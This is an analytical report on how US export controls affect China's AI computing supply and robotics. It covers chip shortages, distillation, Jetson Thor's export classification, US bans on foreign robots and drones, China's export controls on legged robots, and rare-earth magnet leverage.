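Chinese companies have also rationed computing power and chips. After Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, it nearly reached the limit of its servers and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. This is weak evidence of a general shortage by itself, because a popular launch can overload any company. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports stronger evidence: Huawei put off selling its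 AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home. The tripling of H200 server prices in mainland China also suggests a general shortage.

However, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can handle a large training run, but the model's size does not show how good it is or how much time Meituan lost to faults. At the 910C's rated speed, 50,000 chips would equal about 38,000 H100s, almost half of what Huawei has at Horinger.

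### Why good models are weak evidence about the controls

BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that export limits and tighter finance have pushed Chinese developers to focus on using less computing, partly by accepting less precise calculations. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that can switch to 8-bit without harming the model can do the work of two chips with one. But American developers can use the same methods on far more chips, so efficiency helps China catch up with last year's models more than take the lead.

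Another way is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong American model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes much less computing than finding out by experiment how to produce such answers, but it keeps the developer behind, since the American model has to exist first.

Developers also learn from what others publish. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights and describe their methods, so the others can use one company's discovery without repeating its experiments. This sharing helps a lot when a country has few chips.

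A strong Chinese model may show that restricted chips still reach Chinese developers, rather than that the controls are unimportant. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents indicate Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. If the documents are right, the success of Moonshot's Kimi models is weak evidence of what a developer could do without restricted chips.

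For similar reasons, a growing lag would not prove that the controls work. Wang points out that American companies earn more revenue and attract many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones. According to Parekh, Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation in the same month. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from losing chips and how much from losing American models to copy.

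### What a shortage should affect most

A shortage of chips should limit experiments and services before it prevents a company from training one good model. As a hypothetical example, if an American developer has 100,000 chips, a Chinese developer has 10,000, and each uses 5,000 to train its main model, the two models might be about equally good. But the American developer would have 95,000 chips left for experiments and users, and the Chinese developer would have 5,000, a ratio of 19 to 1 compared with 10 to 1 for total chips.

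Parrack argues that this difference will matter more as AI improves. AI models can increasingly do research themselves, so a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas at once. It can also put more AI agents to work in the rest of the economy or in the military. On this view, two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how much work those models do. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) places the prospect of AI systems helping to build better ones at the centre of the American debate over the controls.

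Outsiders can't yet check whether Chinese developers run fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates individual developers' computing power, but so far covers only American companies. Longer gaps between releases would be an indirect sign of fewer experiments. Z.ai's trouble and Moonshot's forecast are consistent with this pattern, but they concern only two companies over a few weeks.

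The shortage is easier to see in services, where Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers. Agents should make it worse, because an agent working through a long task uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering one question. But the number of people who use Chinese models is a misleading measure of China's own capacity, because anyone can download a model whose weights are published and run it on their own servers. A Chinese developer can therefore gain foreign users without any extra chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American chips and cloud services help these models spread. The shortage should therefore hurt most in China itself, and for models whose developers keep the weights private.

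## Chips for robots

US export controls restrict the chips Chinese companies use to train robots much more than the chips inside the robots. Nvidia's best robot chip, Jetson Thor, has a total processing performance (TPP) about 14 per cent below the limit for chips of its kind, and Chinese robot makers could generally still buy it without a licence in early December 2026. The United States became much stricter about robots themselves in 2026, but those measures keep Chinese robots out of America and do little to limit the chips Chinese makers can get.

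### Training a robot and running it

A robot's control model takes in camera images, joint positions and often a spoken instruction, and computes the robot's next movement. Developers train the model in a data centre. To teach a robot to handle objects, people first steer it by remote control, and developers train the model to predict the operator's movements from the camera images. To teach it to walk, developers usually have thousands of simulated copies try to walk at once and reward the ones that stay upright.

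The developers then copy the finished model onto a computer inside the robot. That computer has to respond many times a second on battery power, so it needs a small, efficient chip. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Brings Greater Intelligence to Robotics with Jetson Thor* puts the power use of the top Thor module at 40 to 130 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. A robot could send its camera images to a data centre instead, but a late reply might make it fall over or hit someone.

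Training a robot has so far taken many fewer chips than training a large language model. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on a single GPU. Training robots to handle objects takes much more computing. Nvidia spent roughly 50,000 H100-hours training GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots released in 2025. That is still less than 2 per cent of the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 language model.

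### Whether the controls hold back Chinese robot models

A robot developer using 757 rented H100s, the November 2026 rule's limit per data centre, could repeat the GR00T N1 training run in under three days, or more than 130 times in a year. At $3 per chip-hour, each run would cost $150,000. A company that sells thousands of robots could afford that even if the price tripled.

The limit would matter more if robot models grew as language models have. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, needs roughly 100 times as much computing to train. On 757 H100s, a three-day run would become a nine-month run. The controls probably constrained Chinese robot models less than Chinese language models in 2025, but that could change within a few years.

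Robot developers are also short of data, and more chips can only partly make up for that. Language-model developers could start with the text of the internet, but there was no comparable store of robot movements. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, used about 100 robots to record more than a million demonstrations and published the dataset. China's large robot industry gives it an advantage in collecting such data, which American chip controls don't affect.

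Simulated camera images can supply some of the missing data, but the best data-centre chips are poorly suited to making them. The H100 and H200 lack the circuits that graphics cards use to trace rays of light. The RTX Pro graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered in 2026 could therefore be more useful for this work than licensed H200s.

### Calculating Jetson Thor's TPP

Nvidia's top Thor module, the T5000, has a TPP of 4,140, below the limit of 4,800. The legal definition uses the dense rate, which is 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and 1,035 × 4 = 4,140. The 8-bit rate gives almost the same answer, 517 × 8 = 4,136. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which would put the TPP at 8,280, well over the limit, but that speed assumes sparsity.

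The smaller T4000 runs at 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, according to an Nvidia datasheet. Halving that and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 2,400. The table compares both modules with Nvidia's previous top robot computer, the AGX Orin, and with two data-centre chips.

| Chip | Main use | TPP | Share of 4,800 | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | Robots | about 1,100 | 23% | 205 |
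| Jetson Thor T4000 | Robots | about 2,400 | 50% | 273 |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | Robots | about 4,140 | 86% | 273 |
| H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | 49% | 4,000 |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 330% | 3,350 |

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips with a total processing performance under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Thor qualifies because Nvidia designed it for robots and sells it as a platform for "humanoid robotics and other physical AI applications".

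Without the exemption, Thor would need a licence whatever the size of the chip. With a TPP of 4,140, it would fall below the performance density threshold only if its circuitry covered more than about 2,590 square millimetres, three times the largest area that standard lithography can print as a single chip. If the circuitry covers less than about 700 square millimetres, Thor would fall in the stricter category, alongside the H100.

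The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the chip, so a buyer could in principle fill a data centre with Thors. Four of them have slightly more TPP than an H100 and cost about $12,000 at the launch price for large orders, less than half the price of an H100. But their combined memory bandwidth is a third of an H100's, and the links between them are much slower. They would be poorly suited to training a large model, so the exemption weakens the controls on data centres only slightly.

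For robots, however, the unchanged rule let Chinese companies buy better chips. The best Jetson available in January 2025 was the AGX Orin. When Thor went on sale that August, the TPP of the best robot chip Chinese companies could buy without a licence rose almost fourfold. The rule will restrict the next generation, because a chip with only 16 per cent more TPP than Thor would reach 4,800. Nvidia would then have to withhold it from China or sell it there under a licence or a licence exception.

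### Thor's export classification and a possible new control

Nvidia classifies the T5000 as 5A992.c, the entry for mass-market goods that use encryption, in a product sheet on a distributor's website. This fits the TPP calculation, because a Thor that reached the 3A090 limits would belong in 5A992.z. The 2023 rule added ".z" paragraphs to nine entries for goods that reach those limits. The sheet is preliminary, so it is weaker evidence than a BIS ruling would be, but exporters normally classify their own products.

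Exporters can generally send goods classified under 5A992.c to China without a licence, unless the buyer is subject to other restrictions or the exporter knows that the buyer is a military user. The review policy that BIS (2026) adopted for the H200 in January did not affect Thor, because it applies to chips that need a licence.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported on 30 November that officials were considering tighter export rules for the Jetson line. They had not decided which models, if any, to cover, but the older Orin and Nano were among the candidates.

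BIS would struggle to restrict those chips with a TPP limit. The AGX Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, and a limit low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary gaming cards. Catching the Nano would require a far lower limit. BIS could instead send Nvidia a letter naming the products, as the government did with the H20, or require licences for sales to particular robot makers.

A ban would cause trouble for Chinese robot makers at first. According to EconoTimes, a company leaving Jetson would have to revise its software, then optimise and test its models again, possibly on slower Chinese chips. But China can replace a robot chip more easily than an H200. Thor uses LPDDR5X, a memory common in phones and laptops, which the Chinese company CXMT also makes. A Chinese replacement would therefore not face the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei's data-centre chips.

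### The chips in Chinese robots

Chinese companies made most of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated global shipments at about 13,000, including roughly 5,200 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech, which gave the three companies nearly four-fifths of the market. In July 2026, the German broadcaster DW still described China as dominating the market.

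Robot chips matter for what robots can do, but they add very little computing power compared with China's stock of data-centre chips. If all 13,000 of those robots had contained a Thor, the chips would have totalled about 3,400 H100-equivalents, or 0.2 per cent of the computing power inside China at the time.

Many Chinese robot makers use Nvidia chips for more demanding work. Unitree sells developer versions of its G1 humanoid and its robot dogs with Jetson Orin modules. When Nvidia launched Thor, it named Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot among the early Chinese adopters. Nvidia and Unitree have also worked together on robot applications, according to 台灣大紀元's *輝達與宇樹合造機器人 分析：美管制或再升級* (2026).

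A robot can walk with much less computing power. The G1 also contains a processor from the Chinese company Rockchip, whose AI circuitry performs about 6 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 48, or 1 per cent of the limit. A robot needs far more computing power to recognise unfamiliar objects and follow spoken instructions.

China has some stronger chips too. The carmaker Xpeng puts three of its own Turing chips in its Iron humanoid. Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars, rates its most powerful Journey 6 chip at 560 trillion operations per second. That is close to Thor's dense 8-bit rate, if Horizon counts operations the same way. Horizon's offshoot D-Robotics sells computers for robots.

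However, Horizon has relied on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Under the foundry rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025 and tightened in November 2026, TSMC may need a licence to make a Chinese robot chip. Nvidia is an approved designer, so it can sell a similar chip to the same robot maker without a licence. If BIS also restricts Nvidia's Jetson chips, Chinese robot makers will have to rely on China's crowded factories for their most capable chips.

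### American restrictions on robots

The broadest American measure against Chinese robots came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most wireless devices before they go on sale in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, so new models can no longer get that approval. The change took effect immediately, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

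The ban covers mobile robots weighing more than 2 kilograms that use sensors, network connections and software to navigate on their own. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026) lists humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots among them. Companies may still import and sell models that already had approval, and owners may still use them, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026).

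Beijing accused the United States of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The charge has some merit. The FCC cited a White House finding that foreign governments could take control of networked robots or use them to spy on Americans, which is a reasonable fear about Chinese robots. But the ban also applies to robots from Germany or Japan, unless the Department of War exempts them. The finding also cited reliance on foreign suppliers as a separate reason, and the same argument could justify any policy of favouring domestic industry.

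Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026) called the ban a major blow to China, but the ban may also slow American research. According to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026), American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop and test their models. They can keep buying the approved robots but will miss the improvements in later ones.

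Other measures are narrower. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs. The Pentagon has put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, according to 台灣大紀元. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not contract directly with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy any goods they produce, even through third parties, and the restrictions extend to companies they control.

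None of this bars Nvidia from selling Unitree a Thor, but the Pentagon's list is a warning sign for exporters, who need to know whether a customer is a military user. As of early December 2026, a Chinese robot maker could still buy the best American robot chip even if it lost access to American buyers.

### Drones and other military uses

A weapon needs only a small on-board chip, so controls designed around data centres are a poor way to keep AI out of weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia's V2U attack drone, which can look for targets on its own, used an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese-made computer board. Even the most powerful Orin has less than a quarter of the TPP at which a non-data-centre chip needs a licence. Nvidia sells so many Jetson modules to so many small buyers that requiring licences for them would probably not stop a determined army from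 getting a few thousand.

The Chinese military is also interested in ground robots, and it showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. A robot needs little computing power to walk and carry a gun, but it needs more to choose its own route or target. That need is the best security argument for controlling Jetson chips.

The United States has restricted foreign drones in the same way as foreign robots. In December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. The FCC exempts toy drones and, until January 2028, drones that the Pentagon has cleared or that count as American products under procurement rules. Pillsbury describes a further proposal to stop imports and marketing of "military-grade" foreign drones that already have approval. The robot ban does not apply to robots that already have approval.

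China has responded by restricting what American drone makers can buy. In June 2026 its commerce ministry put ten American organisations on its export control list, which cuts them off from Chinese dual-use goods. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names Red Cat, Teal Drones and Jaia Robotics among them. Earlier Chinese sanctions, imposed on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, forced the company to ration batteries to one per drone.

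### China's own controls on robots

From 29 December 2026, China will also require licences to export certain robots with at least three legs, including models that combine legs and wheels, according to its Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026). Such a robot needs a licence if it reaches any of the limits in the table, works at 55°C or above or at minus 30°C or below, or can communicate by radio or satellite.

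| Property | Limit for robots on feet | Limit for robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Length of jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Height of climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

Unitree's B2, an industrial robot dog, weighs only about 60 kilograms with its battery. But Unitree advertises a top speed of more than 6 metres per second, or 21.6 kilometres per hour, so the B2 will need a licence. The G1 will not need a licence, because the hardware rule covers two-legged robots only if they can join together into a controlled machine.

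Stan (2026) reports in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 per cent. The government gave a military reason for the controls, saying that such robots can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

The rules on software and know-how do cover humanoids, since they apply to every type of legged robot. They cover operating systems, simulators and systems for collecting data and training models, as well as the technology behind robot hands, sensors and navigation. Unitree may need Beijing's permission to share such know-how with Nvidia after 29 December. The ministry exempts motion-control technology for basic research, but a joint product would be hard to describe as basic research.

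The rule on joints, the units that combine a motor, gears and electronics, is less of a threat to foreign robot makers. A joint needs a licence only if its maximum torque exceeds 200 newton-metres, it delivers more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram, and its maker designed it specially for a controlled robot. An American company could therefore still buy Chinese joints designed for humanoids.

### Rare-earth magnets

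China's strongest leverage over American robot makers is its supply of magnets. A humanoid robot has dozens of motors, and the most compact ones use rare-earth magnets, often with small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnets working when hot. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. That month, Elon Musk said the restrictions were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid and that China wanted assurances the magnets were not for military use.

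China announced much broader controls in October 2025. They would have required licences for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. They would also have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted ones, like the American affiliates rule. During the trade truce, China suspended these measures until 10 November 2026, but Chambers (2026), a legal guide, warned companies that China had not abolished them.

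That suspension did not cover the April 2025 licence requirement. In June 2026 China also strengthened its system for reporting illegal rare earth exports, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026). China faces a diversion problem with rare earths similar to the one the US faces with chips, but magnets are much easier to hide than servers.

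American robot makers depend on China for more than magnets. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one of Tesla's Optimus robots would cost about $131,000 without Chinese suppliers and $46,000 with them. If BIS restricts Jetson chips, Beijing could retaliate by delaying magnet licences for American robot makers. These companies would probably find it harder to replace Chinese magnets and motors than Unitree would to replace Jetson chips.
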